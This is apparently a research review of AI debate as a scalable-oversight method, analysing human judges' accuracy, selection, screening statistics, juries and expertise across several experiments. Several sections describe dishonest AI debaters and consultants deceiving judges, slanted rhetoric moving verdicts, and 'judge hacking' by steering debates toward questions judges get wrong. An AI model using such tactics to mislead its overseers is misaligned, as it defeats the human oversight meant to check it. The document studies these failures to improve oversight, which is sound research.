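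A more skilled judge would face the same choice with the same evidence, and could at best recognise that the debate has not settled the question and report a probability near 50%. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will do this when an argument becomes too complex for them, but note that it requires good calibration, and their own judges were overconfident at the top of the probability scale. Changing the debate format may help more here than finding a better judge. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a theoretical protocol for debates that break a complex problem into simpler ones, intended to reduce the advantage of obfuscated arguments.

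### Judges of the detective stories

In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, a slanted style of argument moved verdicts, on average, 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers recruited 400 participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies, and paid a $0.50 bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. Participants never saw the story. They read the six turns of the debate in order, and the software made them wait before moving on. The researchers excluded 31 people who read implausibly fast or could not say what the story was about. Of the remaining 369, 297 had read a debate in which one side used the slanted style, and 72 had read an untouched debate.

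After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing and which side it came from. They had trouble telling slanted debates from untouched ones, reporting bias in 55% of the slanted debates and 49% of the untouched ones. Of those who had read a slanted debate, 30% correctly identified which side was biased.

Judges who identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not. The judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, so those who had just rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. The difference therefore doesn't show that recognising a slant protects a judge from it.

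Judges who recognised which side was slanted were also barely more accurate than those who didn't (52% against 51%). This is probably because half of the slants favoured the truth, so a judge who marks down the slanted side will mark down the truth as often as the lie. Teaching judges to spot rhetorical tricks would therefore improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters used them more than honest ones. If tricks win debates, training will reward debaters on both sides for using them.

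What judges said about their reasons seems more promising at first. Liu and colleagues classified 242 written explanations. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and those who gave other reasons were right 46% of the time. Breaking the figures down by story gives a different picture:

| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Gave another main reason |
|---|---|---|
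| Missing quarterback | 63% right (12 of 19) | 76% right (31 of 41) |
| Diamond necklace | 85% right (29 of 34) | 25% right (4 of 16) |
| The other two stories | 67% right (2 of 3) | 40% right (51 of 129) |
| All four stories | 77% right (43 of 56) | 46% right (86 of 186) |

Nearly all the explanations that relied on physical evidence came from the two easier stories, which raises the 77%, and most of the others came from the two harder stories, which lowers the 46%. Among judges of the same story, those who relied on physical evidence clearly did better only in the necklace story, where a suspect's heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit. Many judges who got that story wrong had focused on another suspect's large coat pockets, which could have hidden a necklace. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest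 checklists as one way to help judges, but a clear benefit in only one story is little reason to put physical evidence on the list.

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the untouched debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%, and 71% of judges chose the first speaker. If judges simply favour whoever speaks first, that is a serious fault, but experimenters can easily work around it.

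But the true side spoke first only in the quarterback and necklace stories. Liu and colleagues treat the design as balanced because each order occurred in two stories. The two stories where the true side spoke second may just have been harder, though, in which case judges would have done worse on them in either order.

On the four untouched debates, the six AI judges that Liu and colleagues used for screening gave five right verdicts out of 12 when the true side spoke first and eight out of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern. This is weak evidence against the idea that the stories in which the true side spoke second were harder. But AI judges may struggle with different stories than people do, or may favour the second speaker. Running every story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with all 100 of their pairs of statements, would separate the effects of story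 and speaking order.

### Errors that do not average out

Averaging can remove some errors. If one judge is tired and another misreads the question, their mistakes are unrelated, and a larger group will usually outvote them. If five judges each have an 84% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 97% of the time.

A majority vote can make systematic errors more likely. On the hardest of the detective stories, only 29% of judges were right, so a majority of five judges drawn from the same pool would be right only about 15% of the time. Extra effort does not always remove a shared error either. In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

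Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries of human judges help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining their verdicts can amplify a bias they share.

In the human juries that Carro and colleagues tried, majority votes after the debate were only about one percentage point more accurate than individual verdicts. If the judges' errors had been fully independent, a majority vote of three such judges would have been about five points more accurate. The sample is too small to show that shared errors caused the shortfall. Discussing the debate in groups didn't help either, as judges were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

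AI judges showed a clearer difference between similar and varied juries. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. With a mixture of models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so they can correct few of each other's mistakes. The equivalent for human juries would be to choose people who make different mistakes, which can't be done by picking the highest scorers alone.

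A pool of judges with high average accuracy can still fail if debaters choose what it judges. Geoffrey Irving examined this problem for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. As in the 2018 proof, he treats the judge as a function H, but he adds some randomness because people are inconsistent. Asking the same question several times deals with the randomness, but it doesn't help if H is systematically wrong about that question. The protocol then has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

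Irving's working assumption is that H is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The share depends on whether the questions are those people normally meet or the narrow ones that debates end on once the debaters have learned to play well. These two sets may be very different.

Suppose that judges are right about 95% of ordinary questions. Training rewards debaters for winning, and a dishonest debater can win by steering the argument towards the other 5%. If 60% of debates end on one of those questions, judges will give the wrong verdict in 60% of debates, even though they still score 95% on ordinary questions. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debaters learned to hack an AI judge. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which style to use, so their experiment does not show whether debaters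 would find such weaknesses in human judges on their own.

Irving also describes a protocol that could tolerate some errors of this kind. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all the questions and replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her case holds up whichever questions Bob chooses, so judge errors on up to a fraction ε of the questions cannot make a false statement win, wherever they occur.

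Some true statements will also lose under this method. If Alice's whole case depends on a few closely related questions, Bob can overrule all of them without using up his allowance. A reader of Irving's post raised this objection, pointing out that the questions relevant to any one problem may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice needs several separate lines of support, which some true statements may not have. Irving was also unsure how well the method would work with debaters whose computing power is limited, as it would be in practice.

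Someone must also choose ε. Another reader asked how an experiment could measure it without known right answers to check the judges against. One reply was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions, then count how often the ordinary judges disagree with them. The alternative was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This sets ε by how much error the protocol can tolerate, which may be less than judges actually make. Measurement is safer, but only if the questions come from debates between trained debaters, because a test made up of ordinary questions could miss the errors that matter most. Researchers can collect suitable questions by watching where those debates end.

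## Selecting judges: how much they differ and how to tell

Recruiting better judges can prevent errors only if some people judge debates reliably better than others and the experimenter can tell who they are. Irving and Askell raised both questions in 2019. Most of the evidence since then comes from the New York University experiment and the larger one by Khan and colleagues. Both teams were mainly studying debate itself and learned about individual judges only incidentally.

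### The best judges at New York University

Michael and colleagues report that their judges varied in skill. The two with the best records judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. Everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time.

Those two judges were, by their own account, Julian Michael and one of his co-authors on the paper. This fits the paper's list of contributions, which names six authors, including Michael, who debated and judged. People who run an experiment know how the questions were produced and how the debaters tend to behave, and they have a strong reason to concentrate. The two judges' record suggests that a judge can get nearly all of these debates right, but it is weak evidence of how well a recruit would do.

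It also changes how to read the overall accuracy of 84%. Judges gave 24 wrong verdicts in 154 human debates, none of them from these two. Everyone else was right in 94 of the remaining 118 debates, or 80%. Someone repeating the experiment without its authors as judges should probably expect accuracy closer to 80%.

A judge can get a good record on a small number of debates by luck. The 154 debates average about eight per participant. If every judge would get 86% of debates right over a very long run, 29% of those who judged eight debates would still score at least 90%, as would 57% of those who judged ten. The top half's record is therefore roughly what a group with no differences in skill might produce.

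A run of 36 correct verdicts is harder to attribute to luck. Two judges with a true accuracy of 86%, picked in advance, would get all 36 right about once in 250 attempts. But the paper reports the best of the 171 possible pairs among 19 people, so the chance of seeing such a run is higher than 1 in 250.

### Estimating skill with a mixed-effects model

Michael and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which combines effects that are the same for everyone with effects that vary from person to person. They did this to check whether debate had beaten consultancy only because better judges did more of the debates, but the model also estimates how much judges differ.

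It works with log-odds. A judge who is right 86% of the time has odds of about 6 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.8. The model adds up four terms:

log-odds of a right verdict = baseline + condition + judge + judge in that condition

The baseline is 1.8, the value for an average judge in a human debate. The condition term adjusts this for the other three conditions, for example by −0.7 for human consultancy. The judge term is positive for a good judge and negative for a poor one, and it applies in all four conditions. The last term lets a judge be unusually good or bad in one condition. Because each judge's record is short, the model combines it with the assumption that the judges' values follow a bell curve around zero, and it estimates how wide the curve is.

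For the judge term, the estimated variance is 0.2, so the standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below average has log-odds of 1.8 − 0.45 = 1.35 in a human debate, which converts to 79% accuracy. One standard deviation above average gives 2.25, or 90%. About two thirds of judges should fall between these values. In the other conditions, the variance of the last term comes on top of the 0.2:

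| Condition | Extra variance | One standard deviation below average | Average judge | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | – | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 2.8 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

In AI consultancy, judges' accuracy seems to have ranged from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. The differences may have had more to do with skill at handling a chatbot than with skill at weighing arguments. Some judges found, for instance, that GPT-4 could reveal the right answer if they asked it to summarise the whole story. Knowing this trick gave a judge a large advantage that would have disappeared against a human consultant.

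The model partly builds in the finding that judges differ least in human debate. It treats human debate as the reference condition and fixes its extra variance at zero. Since a variance cannot be negative, no other condition could have come out with a narrower range. (Adding the variances also assumes that a judge's general skill is unrelated to the adjustment for each condition.)

The estimates are very uncertain, and the paper gives no margins of error for the variances. By a rough calculation, if 19 people each judged eight human debates, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation in skill is only 5.5 points. With so few judges, the standard error of the estimated variance in skill would be about twice the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with judges who do not differ at all, or who differ twice as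 much as estimated. The figure of 2.8 for AI consultancy comes from only 76 sessions, about four per participant.

An experimenter planning a test of judges needs a starting figure, and 79% to 90% is still the best available guess for human debate.

### How long a screening test has to be

Suppose an experimenter gives each candidate some debates with known answers and keeps the people who score best. How well this works depends on the test's reliability, the share of the observed differences between scores that reflects real differences in skill. For a test of n debates,

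reliability = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance in true accuracy between judges and E is the variance of a single verdict. On the New York University estimates, V is 0.055², or about 0.003, and E is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.12. E is therefore about 41 times V, and the formula simplifies to n / (n + 41).

The table below shows what this means for an experimenter who tests a large group with an average accuracy of 85% and keeps the top third:

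| Debates per candidate | Reliability | Top third's score on the test | Top third's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 99% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 95% | 88% |
| 41 | 0.50 | 93% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.83 | 91% | 90% |

The top scorers on a short test are partly the best judges and partly the luckiest, and they will not be as lucky again. A simple correction is to move each score towards the group average:

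estimated true accuracy = average + reliability × (score − average)

A candidate who gets 20 out of 20 has an estimated true accuracy of 85% + 0.33 × 15%, or 90%. If the two authors at New York University judged 18 debates each, their estimated accuracy after the same correction is also about 90%. Because high screening scores tend to overstate true accuracy, an experimenter should never report them as the accuracy of the chosen judges, which should be measured on new questions.

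Even a perfect test would have limited value here. Keeping the third of judges with the highest true accuracy would raise average accuracy from 85% to about 91%. Selection helps more when judges differ more. If the standard deviation of skill were 10 points, 12 debates would be enough for a test reliability of 0.5. In AI consultancy, if the estimate of 2.8 is right, eight sessions would give a reliability of about 0.8.

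Comparing two particular judges takes much longer. Suppose one has a true accuracy of 80% and the other 90%, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of debates each must judge is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196

or about 200. An experimenter who merely has to choose one of the two can manage with fewer. After 20 debates each, the better judge will have the higher score about three times in four.

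Few experimenters could give each candidate a test of 200 debates. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of judging for 6,476 verdicts, or at least nine minutes per verdict. At that rate, 200 debates would take a candidate about 30 hours. Experimenters would also run out of questions, because each judge can take only one per story. After filtering the dataset, Khan and colleagues had 200 questions left for all their experiments with people.

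### Khan and colleagues' experiment

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of science fiction stories as the New York University team, but their debaters and consultants were all copies of an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy chose the one it rated most persuasive. Every session lasted three rounds, and each argument could be up to 150 words for a debater or 300 for a consultant. Software again marked which quotations were genuine.

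Debate and consultancy each came in two versions. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript. In static consultancies, an AI model had asked the questions. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Over four weeks, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, without learning which verdicts were right.

Judges were right 88% of the time in debates, and the static and interactive versions did equally well. This is surprising because Michael and colleagues had found in pilots that debates without a judge's questions could be confusing. It also makes recruitment easier, since judges who only read transcripts can work whenever they like. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearly statistically significant in the static version (p = 0.001) but only barely so in the interactive one (p = 0.048).

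The direct-answer baseline of 60% is less comparable. It came from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so some of the 28-point gain could reflect a difference in difficulty. The debate figure looks reliable, however, because accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across this and earlier experiments with different questions and settings.

#### Hiring and dropping judges

The team hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. They had to be fluent in English and good at general reasoning, which Pareto assessed through referrals and its own vetting. Each earned $35 an hour, including during training.

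In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each. In the second week, they took a test of 24 hard questions about the science fiction stories, six in each version of debate and consultancy, and did not see the answers.

The researchers wanted a method that would also work on hard questions nobody can mark, so they didn't select recruits by accuracy, even though they knew the answers. They measured how often each recruit agreed with the consensus and rated each recruit's written explanations as high, medium or low in quality. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone with a low rating for explanations, which left 21 of the 30. They looked at accuracy only after making these cuts, and it ranked the recruits in nearly the same order as agreement did.

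This is the kind of filter that Irving and Askell hoped for. But the match between the two rankings is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because both rankings come from the same 24 verdicts. When the majority is right about a question, the recruits who agree with it are also the ones who are right. If the majority had been right about all 24, the two rankings would have been identical, even if luck had decided every recruit's place. Agreement in the test week would have to predict accuracy on later questions to show that the filter finds skill.

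It is also impossible to say how much the filter helped, because the nine people who left did not judge the main experiment. The New York University estimates for human debate imply that a test of 24 debates has a reliability of about 0.37, and that dropping the bottom 30% of judges would raise average accuracy by less than two percentage points. The real test may have been somewhat more informative because half of it was consultancies, where judges probably differ more. But consultancies also add luck, because the software decided at random whether a consultant was honest, and some recruits may have faced more dishonest consultants than others.

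#### Differences between the selected judges

Khan and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each of the 21 judges. Accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. Most of the variation in consultancy came from sessions with a dishonest consultant, while accuracy with honest consultants varied about as little as in debate.

Some of this contrast is chance. Each judge gave about 23 verdicts in debates, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 points. But each judge faced only about 11 dishonest consultants, and over 11 sessions the standard deviation from luck is about 14 points for someone who is right 70% of the time. Still, the pattern makes sense, since no opponent is there to supply the evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out.

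The team's data could give a much better estimate of how much judges differ. Including the preliminary experiments, the group gave 3,315 verdicts in debates and consultancies, or more than 150 per judge. Someone could fit the New York University model to these verdicts, although the result would describe only people who had passed the filter.

These judges seem to have made fewer mistakes of their own than those at New York University. The researchers found inattention behind 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and a false intuition behind 5%. Since 12% of verdicts were wrong, inattention contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of all debates and false intuitions in less than 1%, compared with about 6% and 5% at New York University. Selection may be one reason, but these judges also had different debaters and could not stop after one round. Better judges would not have raised accuracy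 much further, since removing every error that involved inattention would have raised it from 88% to at most 91%, and 67% of the wrong verdicts involved poor choices of quotation by the honest debater.

Partway through the preliminary experiments, 16 of the 21 judges answered a survey:

- Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and three found them equally hard.
- Nine found longer arguments easier to judge, and six saw no difference.
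- Seven thought that more than three rounds would be useful.
- Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations.
- None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

These answers describe how the judges thought they worked, which may differ from what they did. But relying on the verified quotations was sensible in this task.

#### Several judges instead of the best one

Several judges had answered each question, so Khan and colleagues also tested combining their verdicts. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. With up to six verdicts per question, this raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Based on the New York University estimates, even perfect selection of the top third of judges would help less.

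The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the group vote. The software generated a new debate for every judge, so combining six verdicts also combined six debates. If the honest debater overlooked the best quotation in one debate, it might have found that quotation in another. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from correcting the judges' mistakes and how much from correcting the debaters'. Voting might help less if all six judges read the same transcript. It also helped less in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

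### Students, hired annotators and online participants

The experiments drew their judges from very different groups:

| Judges | Number | Requirements | Sessions per judge | Accuracy in debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University students and researchers | 19 | At least a year of competitive debating for the 12 undergraduates | About 22 | 84% |
| Annotators from Pareto | 21 of 30 | Fluent English, vetting for reasoning, agreement with others, good explanations | About 45 in the main experiment | 88% |
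| Prolific participants, detective stories | 369 of 400 | Fluent English, 100% approval rate, comprehension checks, plausible reading speed | 1 | About 52% |
| Prolific participants, science and technology | 507 in five conditions | English as first language, 95% approval rate | 1 | 57.6% |

The tasks differed as much as the people did, so these results do not show that online participants are poor judges. The first two groups judged questions about stories they could not see, with the help of verified quotations. Liu and colleagues used detective stories that often misled people, and Carro and colleagues chose subjects that many participants were initially wrong about. None of these teams gave the same debates to people from two groups.

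Such a comparison would be cheap because static debates need only a finished transcript. An experimenter would need about 220 verdicts from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 78% and 88% accuracy. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, so 220 online verdicts would cost about $1,000 before bonuses and fees.

The groups also suit different purposes. Online participants are plentiful, and if each judges one debate, no one's habits affect more than one verdict. But one debate reveals almost nothing about a person's skill, with a reliability of about 0.02 on the estimates for human debate. Members of a small group that stays for months can be measured and trained individually, but a few unusual people can move the group's average, as the two authors did at New York University.

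Pay and commitment differ too. The Pareto annotators earned $35 an hour and worked for several weeks, while Liu and colleagues paid $18 an hour for a single session. A difference in accuracy between two such groups could come from motivation as much as from ability. To find out which mattered, an experimenter would have to pay both groups the same.

### What each screen measures

The most common online screen is the approval rate, the share of a person's earlier submissions that researchers accepted. Most of those submissions were for tasks that had nothing to do with judging arguments. Raising the threshold from 95% to 100% may exclude a few careless people, along with some careful ones who once had a submission rejected. The two Prolific experiments used different thresholds, but they differed in too many other ways to show whether the threshold mattered.

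Comprehension and attention checks also screen for carelessness. Liu and colleagues checked participants' understanding of the task beforehand and of the story afterwards. The second check and a limit on reading speed removed about 8% of participants, and the rest were still right only about half the time. A check that nearly everyone passes can remove people whose verdicts are meaningless, but it can't identify the best judges.

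An attention check given after the debate may exclude more people from some conditions than from others. If jargon or extra length makes a debate harder to follow, more of its readers may fail the check, and those who pass will be unusually attentive. The experiment would then underestimate how much harm the jargon or length does. An experimenter can avoid this by testing attention on a different text before assigning anyone to a debate.

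Liu and colleagues set the reading limit at 400 words a minute. This catches people who click through without reading, but not those who leave the page open while doing something else. The enforced waits between turns had probably already reduced the number of obvious skimmers. A slow reader may be confused, so it would make no sense to reward slowness. Reading speed is best used only to screen out implausibly fast readers.

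Checking how often a judge agrees with other judges gives more information about the verdicts themselves, but it works only when most judges are right. On the hardest detective story, where 29% of judges chose the right suspect, a filter based on agreement would have removed many of the judges who got it right. Such a filter also tends to keep judges who make the same mistakes as each other, which voting cannot correct. An experimenter can reduce both risks by measuring agreement only on questions with known answers that most judges get right, but could then measure accuracy directly instead.

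Written explanations can reveal how a judge reached a verdict, including whether the judge noticed the decisive quotation. But Khan and colleagues rated the explanations on writing quality, and a person can write well while reasoning badly. Rating whether an explanation deals with each side's best point would be a closer measure of judging skill, but nobody in these experiments tested such a rating.

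A qualification test with known answers measures the skill directly. Its main weakness is its length, but an experimenter can use a short test to remove the very worst judges. Someone who guesses will judge 15 or more out of 20 debates correctly only about 2% of the time, while a judge with a true accuracy of 85% will do so about 93% of the time. Twenty debates are therefore enough to separate competent judges from people who are guessing, but far too few to rank the competent ones.

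Some experimenters screen judges on other grounds, such as self-reported expertise or, as Rahman and colleagues did, their opinion on the debate topic. These screens determine what kind of judge the experiment is about, but they do not test how well anyone judges.

### Whether skill carries over to other subjects

None of these experiments measured whether a judge's skill carries over to other subjects. The judges at New York University dealt only with science fiction stories. Khan and colleagues trained their recruits on magazine articles but selected and tested them on science fiction. The Prolific participants judged one debate each, so there was no second score to compare.

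The variances in the New York University model give some indirect evidence about whether a judge's skill carries over between protocols on the same subject. They imply that skill in human debate has a correlation of about 0.63 with skill in human consultancy, 0.50 with skill in AI debate and only 0.26 with skill in AI consultancy. The two authors with perfect scores in human debates also reported doing less well in the other conditions. The correlations are as uncertain as the variances behind them, but they give no reason to assume that a good judge in one protocol will be equally good in another. A change of subject could matter more or less than a change of protocol.

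A direct test would have the same people judge debates on two subjects and compare their scores. If each judge did 41 debates per subject and judges differed as much as they do in the New York University model, each score would have a reliability of 0.5. Luck would then limit the correlation between the two scores to about 0.5, even if skill carried over completely. Detecting a correlation of that size with 80% probability would take about 29 judges, or roughly 2,400 verdicts in total. Khan and colleagues collected nearly that many in their preliminary experiments alone.

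## Expert and non-expert judges

An experimenter who needs a judge for a debate about surgery could recruit a surgeon, an experienced judge of student debates, or someone who has judged dozens of AI debates on other subjects. These are different kinds of expertise, and they would affect the results in different ways.

A surgeon judging a debate about surgery may recognise the right answer before anyone argues for it, which raises the direct-answer baseline. A surgeon can also check claims more easily. A lay judge who reads that a drug is unsafe before an operation has to trust the debater or look it up, and may not realise that this claim is the one worth looking up.

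Judging student debates gives a person practice at weighing arguments but not subject knowledge, such as which drug is unsafe, so it shouldn't change the baseline. But an experienced judge may be quicker to notice that one side never answered an objection, and less impressed by jargon or a confident tone.

Someone who has judged many AI debates is familiar with the protocol and knows which quotations the software has verified, what sort of questions the dataset contains and how a lying debater tends to behave. This knowledge can help a lot in some experiments and not at all in others. The two New York University authors who judged their own debates without a mistake had plenty of it.

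Researchers have rarely separated expertise in argument, in the debate protocol and in the subject being debated. The New York University judges were used to argument and came to know the protocol well, but they judged debates about obscure science fiction stories, a subject on which nobody could be an expert.

### Separating knowledge from the effect of debate

Suppose that subject experts judge debates with 88% accuracy and lay people with 75%. This doesn't show that debate works better with experts, or that it helped them at all, because they might have scored nearly as well without it. To find out, an experimenter has to test both groups with and without debate. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

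| Judges | Answering directly | With a debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Subject experts | 85% | 88% | 3 points |

In this example, the experts are better judges, but almost all of their accuracy comes from prior knowledge. Debate improves the lay people's accuracy much more.

Experts also have less room to improve, so comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading. If debate had raised the experts' accuracy from 85% to 93%, their gain of 8 points would still look small beside the lay people's 20. But debate would have removed more than half of the experts' errors, compared with 44% of the lay people's. The experimenter should decide before the experiment which measure matters.

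Comparing two gains takes more data than comparing two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the gains in the table, the experimenter would need about 180 verdicts in each of the four cells, which means about 360 from experts. Asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, reduces the number of people needed, but judges may stick to an answer they have already given.

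A judge's own knowledge can be mistaken for skill at evaluating an AI system. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the chatbot told them could explain this pattern. People who do this can beat the chatbot without evaluating any arguments, but their advantage will shrink as AI systems come to know everything they know.

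Harder questions might also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern. But the pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, where they had no knowledge of their own to rely on. This makes the knowledge explanation more plausible.

### Non-programmers judging coding questions

A New York University team tried to test a large gap in subject knowledge by running pilots in which non-programmers judged debates about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team wanted to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that no human expert does.

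The code was in Python, and GPT-4 had written incorrect outputs that were meant to look plausible. Judges could question the AI debaters or consultant and use a search engine. All five judges had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, so they knew the protocol but not the subject. In each pilot, all five judged the same four questions, two as debates and two as consultancies.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
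|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easier | Considerably harder |
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the right answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability given to the right answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
| Searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

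The team wrote a postmortem because the models had been too poor at deception to make the test valid. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer a higher average probability when the consultant was dishonest (87.5%) than when it was honest (65.6%). The overall average was 70%, which implies that eight of the ten consultants were honest. The same calculation for the first pilot gives five honest and five dishonest consultants. Judges therefore faced seven dishonest consultants across the two pilots and caught all of them. Their only wrong verdict in consultancy came when the consultant was honest.

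The judges' explanations help to show why. One consultant, pressed to justify its answer, appealed to the function's "metaphorical" meaning, and another wrote that 14 is less than 5. A judge could distrust such claims without knowing Python. For the second pilot, the team gave the models a step-by-step record of what the code does, and altered the dishonest side's copy to support the wrong answer. The models still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder questions the honest side made many too.

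The knowledge gap may also have been smaller than the team intended. One judge in the first pilot reported working out the computation alone, which is possible when a function only adds up a few numbers. Without a direct-answer baseline, it isn't clear how much the judges needed the debaters.

Some programming knowledge could even have misled judges. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were about the same function. It closely resembles the usual routine for writing a number in another base, which would turn 8 into 22 in base 3. But as printed, it subtracts where the usual routine divides, and it returns 222. A judge or debater who recognised the routine and didn't check the arithmetic would choose 22.

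These pilots therefore leave open whether debate works across a large gap in skill. The post's author suggested testing this properly by training models to mislead. Newer models may already be good enough at misleading, since Carro and colleagues' judges were right only about half the time after consulting Claude Opus 4.5. However, the topics in that study were unfamiliar technologies, not code.

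The judges had a search engine because a dishonest debater could, in principle, invent a consistent but false account of how Python works, which only an outside source would expose. They rarely used it, and when they did, some searched for the name of a variable in the function, not realising that the programmer had made it up. A reader of the post suggested asking both debaters what to search for. This would let a lay judge use the expert's knowledge of where to look, although a dishonest debater could recommend a useless search.

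### Lay evaluators who see an AI system's answer

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* (AAAI 2026) tested people without subject expertise on questions that experts had written or checked. Participants saw one answer from an AI system they had reason to doubt and tried to verify it through their own research, rather than judging a debate.

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability.

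The control group saw only GPT-4's answer. The other group also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to help them check the answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

Ten more people did the same task without seeing anything from GPT-4. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people in the main groups, while two others got only 24 and 28. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, about twice what luck alone would produce, so these people probably differed in research skill. In the control group it was only 4 points, as one would expect if most people followed GPT-4 to the same answers. Seeing the AI system's answer may therefore have helped the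 weakest researchers and held back the strongest. However, the group of ten was very small, and people were not randomly assigned to it.

The researchers also checked whether people with legal, medical or artificial-language experience did better, and found no significant effect. But this is a weak test of subject expertise. The team was studying non-experts, and it recorded each kind of experience only as present or absent. The statistical model estimated a single effect of legal experience across all 48 questions, so if lawyers did better on the legal questions but not on those about surgery and Lojban, the estimate would understate their advantage on the legal ones. Testing subject expertise would require comparing lawyers with other people on the legal questions alone.

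Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered incorrectly, and their ratings are indirect evidence that subject knowledge matters. They thought that only 39% of the suggestions, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants couldn't tell which suggestions were likely to help, and some wrote that they had trusted GPT-4's answer because their research turned up nothing against it. An expert might have known that these participants were looking in the wrong place.

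In a preliminary experiment that was closer to debate, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four questions each on the same subjects, with help from the older model GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a short argument for each answer. Accuracy was 55% before any help. It rose to 69% for people who only talked to the model and 73% for those who also read the two arguments, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the result.

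These participants also took four reasoning tests. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and skill at syllogisms (0.15), and had no clear relationship with the other two tests. But with only four questions per person, luck would have hidden most of any real relationship.

### Self-rated expertise in the detective-story debates

Liu and colleagues asked participants about their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and about their familiarity with detective stories and with the persuasive trick used in the debate they had read. None of these predicted higher accuracy. Participants who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with low familiarity (p = 0.048).

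That last result may well be due to chance. When researchers test four unrelated measures, at least one will reach p < 0.05 about 19% of the time even if none has an effect. Liu and colleagues also tested the same measures against a second outcome, which makes a chance result more likely. Regular readers of detective stories might expect a twist and reject the obvious suspect, but the data can't show whether this happened.

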